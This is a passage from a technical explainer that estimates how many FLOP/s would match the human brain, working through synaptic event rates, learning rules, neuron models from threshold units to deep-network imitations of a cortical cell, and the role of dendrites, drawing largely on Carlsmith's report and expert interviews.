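The extremes of these ranges are less likely than the middle, since each combines two extreme values. The top end is also doubtful because part of the energy a spike requires is used at the synapses it reaches. If the brain had 10^15 synapses, each spike would probably use more energy and the average firing rate would have to be lower.

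Repeating the calculation for each region avoids applying cortical values to the cerebellum. The split of neurons between regions below follows BioNumbers, which puts 0.8% of them outside the cortex and cerebellum. The cortical firing rates are Lennie's 0.16 Hz and a rounded upper figure of 1 Hz. The other rates and the figure of 10,000 synapses per neuron for the rest of the brain are illustrative guesses.

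| Where the spikes arrive | Synapses | Spikes per synapse per second | Synaptic events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | 1.5 × 10^14 | 0.16 to 1 | 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.5 × 10^14 |
| Granule cells (69 billion × 4) | 2.8 × 10^11 | 1 to 10 | 2.8 × 10^11 to 2.8 × 10^12 |
| Purkinje cells (28 million × 200,000) | 5.6 × 10^12 | 0.1 to 1 | 5.6 × 10^11 to 5.6 × 10^12 |
| Rest of the brain (0.7 billion × 10,000) | 7 × 10^12 | 1 to 10 | 7 × 10^12 to 7 × 10^13 |
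| Total | 1.6 × 10^14 | | 3 × 10^13 to 2.3 × 10^14 |

The total is around 10^14 events per second, near the middle of the usual range. It leaves out the cerebellum's less common cell types, and its range is too narrow because it treats the number of synapses as known. The cortical firing rate affects the total most, since raising it from 0.16 to 1 Hz adds more than 10^14 events per second. Halving the number of cortical synapses, in line with Shapson-Coe's fragment, would remove about a third of the total at either end of its range. Using the stereological count of 109 billion granule cells instead of 69 billion would add less than 1% at either end.

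### Common errors

The most damaging error is to use a peak firing rate as an average. At 100 Hz, 1.5 × 10^14 cortical synapses would handle 1.5 × 10^16 events per second, about 100 times the upper figure in the table. Individual neurons can fire this fast, but Lennie's energy budget rules out the whole cortex doing so at once. A computer that simulates the brain may need spare capacity for bursts in one region, but much less than it would need if every neuron fired at its maximum rate.

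A synapse can be counted twice, once as an output of the sending neuron and once as an input of the receiving neuron. To correct for this, *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron and halves the result. Halving is right if the per-neuron figure includes both inputs and outputs, as AI Impacts' figure of 3,600 to 6,400 does, but it gives half the true total if the figure includes only inputs. Pakkenberg's total doesn't need halving, because stereologists count the synapses themselves.

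AI Impacts notes that when fast and slow neurons have different numbers of synapses, the average spike rate at synapses differs from the average firing rate of neurons. Suppose half of the neurons fire at 0.1 Hz and half at 1.9 Hz, for an average of 1 Hz. If each fast neuron has three times as many synapses as each slow one, the average synapse receives 1.45 spikes per second, so an estimate based on the neurons' average would be about 30% too low. If the slow neurons have three times as many synapses instead, the average synapse receives 0.55 spikes per second, and the estimate would be about 80% too high.

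## Costing synaptic transmission and learning

Roughly 10^14 synaptic events occur in the brain each second. To convert this rate into FLOP/s, an estimator has to decide how many FLOPs each event needs for transmission (its immediate effect on the receiving neuron) and for learning (any change it makes to the synapse).

### One addition per event

The simplest model needs one FLOP per event, to add the synapse's weight to a running total that represents the receiving neuron's membrane potential.

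Artificial neural networks seem to need two FLOPs per input, because they multiply each input by a weight before adding it. But a spike either arrives or it doesn't, so a computer simulating a synapse would only multiply the weight by one or zero and can skip the multiplication. The inputs of an artificial network are also more like firing rates than single spikes, and as Carlsmith notes, a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate. If it needs five, two FLOPs cover all five spikes, or 0.4 FLOPs per spike.

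The calculations can also use low-precision numbers. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Christof Koch that noise limits a neuron's membrane potential to 6 or 7 bits of resolution, or about one part in a hundred. Most estimates for synaptic weights are lower still, so Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. A Rubin GPU performs more than 100 times as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 32-bit ones.

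The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann told Carlsmith that, leaving learning aside, most people assume a single weight is enough to model a spike's immediate effect. However, this is a modelling convention that nobody has tested across a whole brain.

### What one addition leaves out

Synapses are unreliable. The chance that a spike releases transmitter from a given release site ranges from less than 10% to more than 90% across synapses. A computer can simulate this by drawing a random number and comparing it with the release probability, which adds only a few operations. Christiano also expected this to take little computation. The brain can make a synapse more reliable by giving it more release sites, so Carlsmith suspects that much of the randomness exists because reliability uses resources, not because the brain needs randomness. Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed neuron models, was less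 sure. He thought the brain might manipulate the randomness in complicated ways, although network models almost never include it.

Timing is a more serious omission. The receptors' ion channels open and close over many milliseconds, so the synapse's conductance (how easily ions flow through it) rises and then fades. Modeling a synaptic event as a single addition treats this change as an instant jump. Two spikes that arrive 5 milliseconds apart may together push a neuron over its threshold even if they would not do so 50 milliseconds apart.

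The electrical engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar included this time course in his 2010 book *Ultra Low Power Bioelectronics*. He allowed 40 FLOPs per event for a response lasting 20 milliseconds, which would be two FLOPs per millisecond. Neither Carlsmith nor Marblestone was sure exactly how he arrived at the figure. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Marblestone agrees that a model without any time course would give the wrong output, but he doubts that the model needs the exact shape or has to recalculate it for every spike. He expects modellers could simplify the calculation or leave it out.

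When many synapses on a neuron have the same time course, a standard simplification is to add their conductances and track the sum instead of each response separately. If a neuron has 10,000 synapses that each receive 0.5 spikes per second, it receives 5,000 events per second. Calculating every response separately at 40 FLOPs per event takes 200,000 FLOP/s. Tracking the sum takes 5,000 additions per second, plus about four FLOPs every millisecond to update it, for a total of about 9,000 FLOP/s, or 1.8 FLOPs per event. Synapses with different receptors or on different branches need separate sums, but even ten sums take only about 9 FLOPs per event. An estimate of 40 FLOPs per event therefore looks high for the time course alone.

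The synapse's molecular machinery is harder to assess because much of it is poorly understood. Some of it may only maintain the synapse's weight. Marblestone can imagine a synapse whose effect depends on the neuromodulators present, its recent spikes, ion concentrations and the time since the receiving neuron last fired, and he compares this to a machine with dozens of possible states. But these influences add to the FLOPs per spike only if they change from one spike to the next. If they adjust the weight slowly, a computer simulating the synapse can use the same weight for many spikes before updating it.

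Marblestone would find thousands of FLOPs per event "very strange", because a synapse has room for a limited number of mechanisms, each of them noisy. He is fairly comfortable with 1 as a low estimate and 100 as a high one, and his best guess is 10 to 100. Carlsmith also uses 1 to 100 for transmission. He chose the upper figure to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and to allow for mechanisms he might have missed. Multiplying this range by 10^13 to 10^15 events per second gives his overall range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

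### Counting events or time-steps

These estimates assume that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time-step, often once a millisecond, which gives 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. At one FLOP per update, the total equals or exceeds the top of Carlsmith's range, and at 100 FLOPs per update it reaches 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

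The choice between counting operations per spike and per time-step affects this part of the estimate more than any other. A synapse that receives 0.5 spikes per second gets one spike every 2,000 milliseconds on average, so updating it every millisecond takes 2,000 times as many operations as updating it only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith reports that Sandberg and Bostrom count by time-steps, as does Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for very detailed brain simulations. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues combined the two approaches in a large 2009 simulation of the cortex, updating neurons at every time-step but synapses only when a spike arrived.

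Counting events rather than time-steps is reasonable if the computer can calculate what happened between one event and the next. Suppose a synapse contains a chemical trace of its last spike that fades at a fixed rate, and the next spike comes two seconds later. The computer can store the time of the last spike and calculate the remaining trace with one exponential function, which takes roughly ten FLOPs, instead of updating the trace at each of 2,000 one-millisecond time-steps. This shortcut fails if several quantities in the synapse interact in a way that no simple formula describes, or if they respond continuously to the receiving neuron's voltage. The estimate may then have to count time-steps, at least for the synapses involved.

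Existing chips also make it hard to benefit from the idle time, because they are fastest when they perform the same operation on long rows of numbers, including the zeros. Rubin's "sparse" mode skips some zeros, but its peak speed is only about 1.4 times that of the dense mode, far short of a factor of 2,000. Carlsmith treats this as an engineering problem and counts only the useful operations. That is fair for his question, but a brain model run on GPUs would probably need more capacity than his figures suggest.

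### Learning rules

A machine that matches the brain must be able to learn new tasks, so it needs enough FLOP/s for learning as well as for performing tasks it already knows. Neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns. The best anyone can do is estimate the FLOP/s required by the learning rules that they and AI researchers have proposed. Carlsmith's figures come mainly from conversations with experts, and he marks several as very uncertain.

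| Learning rule | Approximate cost | Standing as an account of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | 3 to 5 FLOPs per update of a synapse | Widely used in brain models |
| Node perturbation | Less than twice a network that does not learn | Probably needs more data than people do |
| Gradient descent | About twice a network that does not learn | Disputed |
| Benna and Fusi's synapse | Perhaps 2 to 30 times a model with one number per synapse | Some theorists favour this type of model |
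| Second-order methods | Very large, growing as a power of the network's size | Marblestone knows of no proposal for how the brain could do it |

A Hebbian rule changes a synapse's weight according to the activity of the two neurons that the synapse connects. In a basic version, the computer uses three FLOPs to multiply the sender's activity by the receiver's, multiply the result by a learning rate, and add that to the weight. Some versions include another factor, such as a reward signal. Marblestone gives the example of a synapse that strengthens if both neurons were active and dopamine was present within roughly the last three seconds. The extra factor adds one multiplication, but the synapse also has to store a record of the activity until the dopamine arrives.

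Gradient descent is the usual way to train artificial networks. A forward pass produces an output, then a backward pass works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it. The two passes take about the same amount of computation, so training takes about twice as much as the forward pass alone. A stricter count is closer to three times as much, because the backward pass has to both send the errors back through the network and calculate a change for every weight. Konrad Kording, Barak Pearlmutter and Blake Richards all favoured estimates in this range, though it is debatable whether the brain does anything like gradient descent. In the theories Marblestone describes, different parts of a neuron's dendrites handle the two passes, and he doesn't think combining them would take much computation.

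Node perturbation trains a network by making random changes to it and keeping those that lead to reward. This takes less computation per second than gradient descent, but large networks learn much more slowly with it. Richards thought people learn from too little data for the brain to use this method.

Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed their model in 2016 to deal with a conflict between learning and remembering. A synapse that changes easily soon overwrites old memories, while a rigid one cannot form new ones. Their synapse contains several linked quantities, some of which change quickly and others slowly, so a new experience can affect it without immediately erasing what it already stores. In 2018 Christos Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 such quantities per synapse to an artificial network, and the network took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. This difference explains the wide range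 in the table. Running time is an imperfect measure of FLOPs, since the chip may have had spare capacity, but 30 quantities need not require 30 times as much computation. If each changes half as fast as the one before it, the computer can update it half as often, and updating all 30 then takes no more than twice the computation of updating the fastest one.

Second-order methods also use the curvature of the error, meaning how its slope changes as the weights change. The full version requires a number for every pair of weights. For 2 × 10^14 synapses, that is 4 × 10^28 numbers, far more than a brain could store. Christiano thought it extremely implausible that the brain uses such a method, and nobody has given a good reason to include it in an estimate.

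The remaining rules fit within 1 to 100 FLOPs per event, which is also Carlsmith's range for learning. Adding the same range for transmission gives 2 to 200, but he works only to the nearest order of magnitude, so he leaves the total at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. How much compute each factor in the table adds also depends on what it multiplies. Doubling one FLOP per event adds almost nothing, but doubling the compute for a very detailed model of every neuron could add more than the rest of the estimate combined.

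### Slow changes and energy

Many of the changes involved in learning are too rare to add much to the total. In adult mice, 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, disappeared and formed over two weeks. If a human brain with 2 × 10^14 synapses replaced 5% of them every two weeks, it would replace about 8 million per second. Each replacement could take 12 million FLOPs before the total matched one FLOP for each of 10^14 synaptic events per second. De Schutter pointed out that networks can rewire themselves within tens of minutes. Even if the brain replaced 5% of its synapses every half hour, each replacement could take 18,000 FLOPs before the total reached the same level.

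Chemical changes inside cells are faster than this but still slow compared with spikes. Many reactions in synapses take seconds, and biologists call it "rapid" when a cell switches on a gene within minutes.

Slow changes in synapses can still depend on fast calculations. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to which of the two neurons it connects fired first, and the result depends on timing differences of a few milliseconds. Researchers can reliably produce this effect in tissue kept alive in a dish, but direct evidence from living brains is limited. Short-term plasticity, which lasts from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds, also depends on rapid changes in calcium and transmitter. An estimate therefore has good reason to ignore the growth of new synapses because it is slow, but this reasoning is much weaker for the chemistry that follows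 each spike.

Carlsmith also considers the brain's energy use. In Lennie's budget for the neocortex, 54% of the energy goes to spikes and to maintaining the neurons' resting voltage. The other 46% covers learning and everything else, including 10% for the resting voltage of glia. If FLOPs were proportional to energy, adding learning would less than double the total. This is the weakest of the arguments for a low figure, because there is little reason to think the two are proportional. A chemical reaction that uses almost no energy may take many FLOPs to model.

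### Kording's ion channels

Kording doubts that synapses are the right thing to count. He suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may also tune its ion channels. A neuron has far more channels than synapses, so an estimate based on synaptic weights could miss most of what the brain adjusts. Kording added that current techniques measure changes in ion channels very poorly, which is why neuroscientists tend not to study them, so the shortage of evidence for his view is not strong evidence against it.

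How much this would add depends on how many channels the brain can adjust independently, and how often. If, for illustration, each of the 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex separately adjusted 30 types of channel in each of 1,000 patches of its membrane, there would be 4.8 × 10^14 adjustable quantities, a few times the number of synapses. Updating each of them once a second at 5 FLOPs per update would take 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is well within Carlsmith's range, but updating them every millisecond would take 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is well above it. Kording's suggestion therefore raises the estimate dramatically only if the tuning is both widespread and fast, which nobody has shown.

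### A worked example

Take a brain with 2 × 10^14 synapses that each receive an average of 0.5 spikes per second. Allow 1 FLOP per event for transmission and 5 for a Hebbian update:

2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.5 events per second = 10^14 events per second

10^14 events per second × (1 + 5) FLOPs = 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s

Learning accounts for five-sixths of the total. If the computer instead did the same six FLOPs for each synapse every millisecond, it would need 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

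Sarpeshkar's figures give a much higher result even though he counts events. He assumed 240 trillion synapses and an average firing rate of 5 Hz. For each event he allowed 1 FLOP for multiplying by the weight, 40 for the time course and 10 for learning, which he rounded to 50:

2.4 × 10^14 synapses × 5 events per second = 1.2 × 10^15 events per second

1.2 × 10^15 events per second × 50 FLOPs = 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

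He also included the neurons' firing decisions, but these add only about 1%. His total is 100 times the one in the first example because he used 1.2 times as many synapses, about 8 times as many FLOPs per event, and a firing rate 10 times as high.

The firing rate of 5 Hz is the least defensible of Sarpeshkar's three assumptions. Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each cortical neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Sarpeshkar presented 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s as a lower bound, but it depends on the 5 Hz rate. At 0.5 Hz, his other assumptions give 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

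Sarpeshkar (2012), in *Ultra Low-Power Biomedical and Bio-Inspired Systems*, estimates that the brain uses about 0.2 femtojoules (0.2 × 10^-15 joules) per FLOP. At his total of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, this comes to 12 watts, which is close to the brain's actual power use. This agreement does not support his total, because the brain doesn't perform FLOPs, so nobody can measure its energy per FLOP. A total of 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s would fit the same 12 watts at 20 femtojoules per FLOP.

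## Costing one neuron's firing decision

Once its inputs have arrived, a neuron either fires or stays silent. Most simulations update every neuron at least once a millisecond, so a neuron that fires once a second takes at least 1,000 updates per spike. The brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron, but these frequent updates offset much of that difference when estimating compute. Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that the compute for the firing decision would be "in the noise", which would be right if a computer had to do the calculation only when a neuron fires.

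### From a threshold to ion channels

The simplest model compares the sum of a neuron's inputs with a threshold. The estimate for synapses already includes the additions, so the decision itself takes about one FLOP. At one decision every 10 milliseconds, 10^11 neurons need 10^13 FLOP/s. Artificial neural networks made of similar units perform very complex tasks, and designers can often replace one nonlinear function with another, which suggests the exact rule may not matter much. However, a bare threshold unit has no memory, so it can't combine an input with one that arrived in an earlier time-step.

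In an integrate-and-fire model, a neuron's voltage rises or falls with each input, drifts back towards its resting level over about 20 milliseconds, and resets after a spike. Izhikevich, whose 2004 operation counts Carlsmith relies on, puts such models at roughly 5 to 13 FLOPs per millisecond. The basic version does not reproduce some common behaviour. Given a steady input, many cortical neurons fire quickly at first and then slow down, and some delay their first spike by an amount that depends on the strength of the input.

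Izhikevich's own model captures both effects with two equations:

v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

u′ = a(bv − u)

Here v is the voltage in millivolts, I is the input, and u is a recovery variable that opposes firing. When v reaches 30, the computer records a spike, resets v to a value c and adds d to u. Different values of a, b, c and d give different types of neuron. Advancing both equations by one millisecond takes 12 arithmetic operations, and checking for a spike makes 13, which matches Izhikevich's count. Simulating 10^11 neurons this way takes 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

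The Hodgkin-Huxley model of 1952 describes a neuron's ion channels. One equation tracks the voltage, and three more track how far the gates of the sodium and potassium channels have opened. The gates move fast during a spike, so a simulation needs time steps of about 0.1 milliseconds. Izhikevich estimates that each step takes 120 FLOPs, or 1,200 per millisecond, which gives 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons.

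This extra detail lets a modeller predict the shape of a spike or the effect of blocking one type of channel, but a machine that matches the brain's abilities may not need it. Izhikevich argues that a change of coordinates turns a class of such models into his own. Christiano finds it hard to describe any function for which the Hodgkin-Huxley model would be a better building block than something simpler.

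About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives provide a test because they have a known task, which is to produce the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. Single-compartment models, which treat the whole cell as one point, reproduce these rhythms well. Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit and found that very different settings could produce much the same rhythm. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that most models can't reproduce its smooth transitions between modes of operation.

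The time-step matters as much as the model. Some large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise correctly only with steps of about 0.001 milliseconds, at least with standard numerical methods, which would multiply the totals by up to 1,000. But Chris Eliasmith uses one-millisecond steps in spiking networks that recognise digits. Sarpeshkar counted 1,200 FLOPs per spike rather than per millisecond, which at one spike per second cuts the Hodgkin-Huxley total from 1.2 × 10^17 to 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Christiano doubts that a computer must check at every step whether the neuron fires. It could collect the inputs over a longer period and then work out when the neuron would have fired.

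### How well simple models predict spikes

Researchers usually test these models by injecting a fluctuating current into a neuron in a dish and comparing its spikes with the model's. In Carlsmith's survey, an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold predicted 59.6% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex, and 81.6% of those of an interneuron, which acts on cells nearby. A 2012 review by Richard Naud and Wulfram Gerstner gives 60% to 82% for pyramidal neurons and up to 100% for fast-spiking interneurons. These are percentages of the predictable spikes only, because a real neuron does not respond identically to the same current every time.

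These tests overstate the models' accuracy because current injected into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, where most inputs arrive. Naud and colleagues partly addressed this in 2014 by injecting current into both the cell body and the main upper dendrite of layer 5 pyramidal cells. A two-compartment model scored 72% after they allowed for the neuron's own variability, close to the 76% that the best models had reached with current injected only into the cell body. But two injected currents are far simpler than the input from thousands of active synapses.

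Nobody knows how well a neuron model must score to be good enough. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting a conversation's volume, common sounds and turn-taking without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. If only firing rates matter, simple models may already be adequate. But in some sensory systems, millisecond differences in the timing of single spikes carry information. Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman found that changing one spike in a large simulated network completely reorganised its firing within half a second. Real brains tolerate noise that shifts spikes, so they probably don't depend on exact timing everywhere.

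### Computation in the dendrites

All the models so far, apart from the two-compartment one, are point neurons. They add up the inputs as if every synapse were in the same place. In a real neuron, nearby inputs can interact before their effects reach the cell body.

Much of this interaction depends on NMDA receptors, which respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate. At the resting voltage, a magnesium ion blocks the receptor's channel even when glutamate has bound to the receptor. The block lifts only when other inputs have raised the voltage nearby. Several inputs close together on a branch can therefore have a much larger effect than the same inputs scattered across the cell, and can set off a local spike in the dendrite. NMDA currents also last for tens of milliseconds, so a branch responds to its recent history as well as to the latest input.

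In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel modelled a pyramidal neuron as a two-layer network. Each branch adds its own inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and the cell body then does the same with the branches' outputs. The network explained 94% of the variance in a detailed simulated neuron's response, compared with 82% for a single layer. Early work of this kind predicted average firing rates, as the review *Dendrites and Efficiency* points out, and predicting each spike is harder.

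In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues reported an unusual type of dendritic spike in human neurons from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. The spike is largest when the input only just reaches the threshold and shrinks as the input gets stronger. A branch with this property can respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. This function is called exclusive OR, and a single threshold unit cannot compute it. Point neuron models leave this property out, but adding it may take little computation, since a function that rises and then falls takes perhaps ten FLOPs.

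In living rats, dendritic spikes were 5 to 10 times as frequent as spikes in the cell body. They use scarce energy, so they presumably do something useful. Some active dendritic mechanisms may only boost distant inputs that would otherwise fade on the way to the cell body, which would make a neuron with elaborate dendrites behave more like a point neuron.

### A deep network for one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, investigated how large an artificial network must be to imitate one cortical neuron. They used a simulated neuron because nobody can control all the inputs of a living cell. The simulation modeled a layer 5 pyramidal cell from the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch, with 12 ion channels in each dendritic compartment. They fed random spikes to its synapses and trained networks to predict its voltage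 and spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from the inputs alone.

Spike prediction was scored by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher spike score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Simulated neuron | Network that imitated it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire, 100 synapses | 1 hidden unit | 0.997 |
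| Layer 5 cell without NMDA currents | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA currents | 7 layers of 128 channels | 0.991 |

None of the ordinary fully connected networks tested could imitate the full cell. That took a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters to a sliding window of past input. NMDA currents accounted for most of the difficulty. Without them, synapses on the cell's uppermost dendrites had almost no influence on its spikes, and the cell was much easier to imitate. Complexity also grew with the size of the dendritic tree, as a network needed only four hidden units to imitate a single branch with nine NMDA synapses.

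The journal version of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021) gives five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, a page from ELSC, the Jerusalem brain-research centre where the work took place, puts the equivalent at 600 to 900 artificial "point neurons" per cortical cell. This count understates the arithmetic, because each unit in the first layer takes input from every synapse at many moments in time.

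Carlsmith calculated the arithmetic for 1,278 inputs and a window of 35 milliseconds in each layer, and the lead author told him that the result looked about right. Each step below is a multiplication followed by an addition:

First layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million

Next six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million

One neuron takes about 9 million steps per millisecond, or 18 million FLOPs, which is roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thought the brain's tasks were unlikely to require that much.

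Multiplying the estimate for a layer 5 cell by all the brain's neurons makes little sense, because most of them are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have about four inputs each, not 1,278. Counting only the 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex lowers the total to about 3 × 10^20. The 28 million Purkinje cells have 200,000 inputs each, but even if each took 156 times as much computation as a layer 5 cell, together they would add only about 9 × 10^19.

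The first layer also wastes most of its arithmetic on zeros. If each input receives one spike per second, only one entry in a thousand is nonzero. A computer that skipped the zeros would avoid almost all of the first layer's arithmetic, and so more than 60% of the total.

Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound, since their training may have missed a smaller one, and they released their data so that others could search for one. In an early version of the paper, they reported that the network ran about 2,000 times as fast as the simulation it imitated. From this, Carlsmith very loosely estimates that running the full simulation for every neuron would take 10^24 FLOP/s.

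### The tree argument

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith that the shape of dendrites limits how much they can compute. A branch adds some of the neuron's inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Branches join as they approach the cell body, and a dendritic tree cannot have more junctions than inputs.

Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allow 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per nonlinear function. A point neuron needs 1,000 FLOPs to add the inputs and 10 for its firing decision, or 1,010 in all. Now divide the inputs among 10 branches. Each branch takes 100 FLOPs for additions and 10 for its nonlinear function, and the cell body takes another 10 to add the branches' outputs and 10 to decide whether to fire:

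10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

The dendrites add only 11% to the point neuron's FLOPs. In the extreme case, where every input has its own nonlinear function, the total is about 11,000 FLOPs, 11 times that of the point neuron. The seven-layer network takes much more because each of its units receives all the outputs of the layer below, while dendritic branches are not connected in this way.

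This argument assumes that the computer adds all 1,000 inputs at every time-step, but the usual estimates for synapses count only the spikes that arrive. At one spike per second per input, about one spike arrives each millisecond and takes one FLOP to add. With 10 more for the firing decision, a point neuron needs 11 FLOPs per millisecond. Updating 100 branches every millisecond would take another 1,100, so the dendrites would increase the neuron's total about a hundredfold. Even so, 16 billion such neurons would need only 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range. Spikes that travel back from the cell body into the dendrites further complicate the estimate. Druckmann found arguments of this kind unconvincing, though several other experts were sympathetic.

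### A smaller imitation

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) matched the same simulated cell with a far smaller model. The model has about 20 memory units that fade at different rates, and a small network with one hidden layer updates them by combining their values with the new input. A convolutional network has no memory between time-steps, so it has to reprocess a window of past input every millisecond. The smaller model reached the target AUC of 0.991 with 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million for the convolutional network.

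A second version first adds up the inputs on each of 45 artificial branches. This reduced the model to 8,104 parameters, and a smaller version with 5,329 still scored 0.9915. That fits the tree argument well, since inputs on the same branch could simply be added and most of the nonlinearity came afterwards. The shortcut depends on knowing which synapses are neighbours, and the model became less accurate when Spieler and colleagues ignored the order of the inputs.

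Simple models did much worse on the same data. An integrate-and-fire neuron with trained weights reached an AUC of 0.912, and adding a single adaptive threshold did not improve it. Removing the hidden layer from the larger model also reduced its accuracy significantly. So the cell has complex behaviour that a point neuron does not reproduce, but imitating it takes thousands of parameters rather than millions.

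Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, so 5,329 parameters require 1.1 × 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. The table includes the larger version's cost, calculated the same way.

| Model of one neuron | FLOPs per ms | 10^11 neurons (FLOP/s) | 16 billion cortical neurons (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit, 10 ms steps | 0.1 | 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 2.1 × 10^14 |
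| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1.9 × 10^16 |
| Leaky memory with branches, 5,329 parameters | 11,000 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^17 |
| Leaky memory, 53,000 parameters | 110,000 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^18 |
| Seven-layer network | 18 million | 2 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^20 |

The branched model could require even less computation. Of its 5,329 parameters, 2,925 are synaptic weights, which a computer uses only when a spike arrives. All the inputs on a branch fade at the same rate, so the computer can track their sum instead of each input separately. The remaining 2,400 or so parameters take about 5 × 10^6 FLOP/s per cell, or 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the cortex, nearly 4,000 times less than the seven-layer network.

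Neither model imitates a human neuron. In a December 2024 preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues used deep networks to compare simulated pyramidal cells from humans and rats. The human cells were more complex, mainly because of their larger, differently branched dendrites and stronger NMDA effects. The preprint's complexity index doesn't convert directly into FLOPs. If a human cell took ten times as much computation as the rat cell, the branched model's total for the cortex would rise from 8 × 10^16 to 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

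Small imitations are also useful to people who want biological detail. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) discusses work by Viktor Oláh and colleagues, who trained artificial networks to stand in for realistic neuron models so that they could simulate large circuits faster.

### Imitating a neuron and matching its abilities

Even if we knew the least computation needed to imitate a neuron, a machine that matches the brain's abilities might need far less. Carlsmith notes that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do the computing that a supercomputer does. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *It's possible much of that supposed additional complexity isn't useful*, gives the example of a transistor. A first approximation to its physics takes three equations with 22 parameters, but a digital chip only needs the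 transistor to be on or off.

This worry is more serious because the inputs were random, so the networks had to match the simulated cell's response to any pattern of spikes, including ones that may never occur in a brain. They also had to predict the cell's voltage, which most other neurons never detect.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed settling the matter by teaching a layer 5 neuron a task that a network of this size can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If a single neuron succeeded, the case for a high figure would be much stronger, but Christiano is very sceptical that one could. In a simpler test, described in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) trained a simulated cell of the same type to sort patterns of 1,000 active synapses. They used the learning rule for a perceptron, a basic threshold unit, and the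 cell performed about as well as an ordinary perceptron. This result gives no evidence that the cell can compute more than a perceptron, though a rule designed for simple units may not be able to exploit the dendrites.

A single leaky memory model learned the hard task of judging whether a path connects two dots in an image of 128 by 128 pixels, and was right 77% of the time. But it used 150 memory units, compared with about 20 for imitating the cell, and Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from this result about what a biological neuron can learn. Zador said in Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) that it is an open question whether replacing artificial neurons with small deep networks would bring any computational advantage.

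Carlsmith allows 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for firing decisions, the same range as for synaptic transmission. He takes Izhikevich's model, which needs about 10^15 FLOP/s, as a reasonable default and thinks a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron would be more than enough. Zador expects something like integrate-and-fire neurons to be adequate, while Larson thinks such simple models are unlikely to be enough. The leaky memory results make the upper end of the range easier to defend. If human cells are not much harder to imitate than this one rat cell, 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s would be enough to imitate every cortical neuron fairly closely.

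## Checking glia, neuromodulators and molecular signals

Neurons also influence one another through slow-acting chemicals, direct electrical contacts and glia, and many chemical processes take place inside each cell. Some of this clearly matters to behaviour. But Amodei stressed to Carlsmith that the question for an estimate is whether including it would take many more FLOP/s than spikes, synapses and learning already need. A process can have broad effects and add little computation, just as turning down the volume of a digital recording changes every sound in it but takes only one multiplication per sample.

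### Four tests

Carlsmith compares each mechanism with ordinary neuron signalling on its speed, its spatial precision, how often it occurs, and the evidence that it contributes to the brain's tasks.

A slow signal usually takes fewer calculations per second to model. But a signal can be slow to start, slow to arrive or slow to have an effect, and a slow result can depend on fast calculations, as with changes in synapses. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Marblestone adds that slow processes could still need a lot of compute if there are enough of them and they interact in complicated ways. Marder told Carlsmith that neuroscientists separate fast processes from slow ones partly because their experiments and models require it, but the two interact in a real nervous system.

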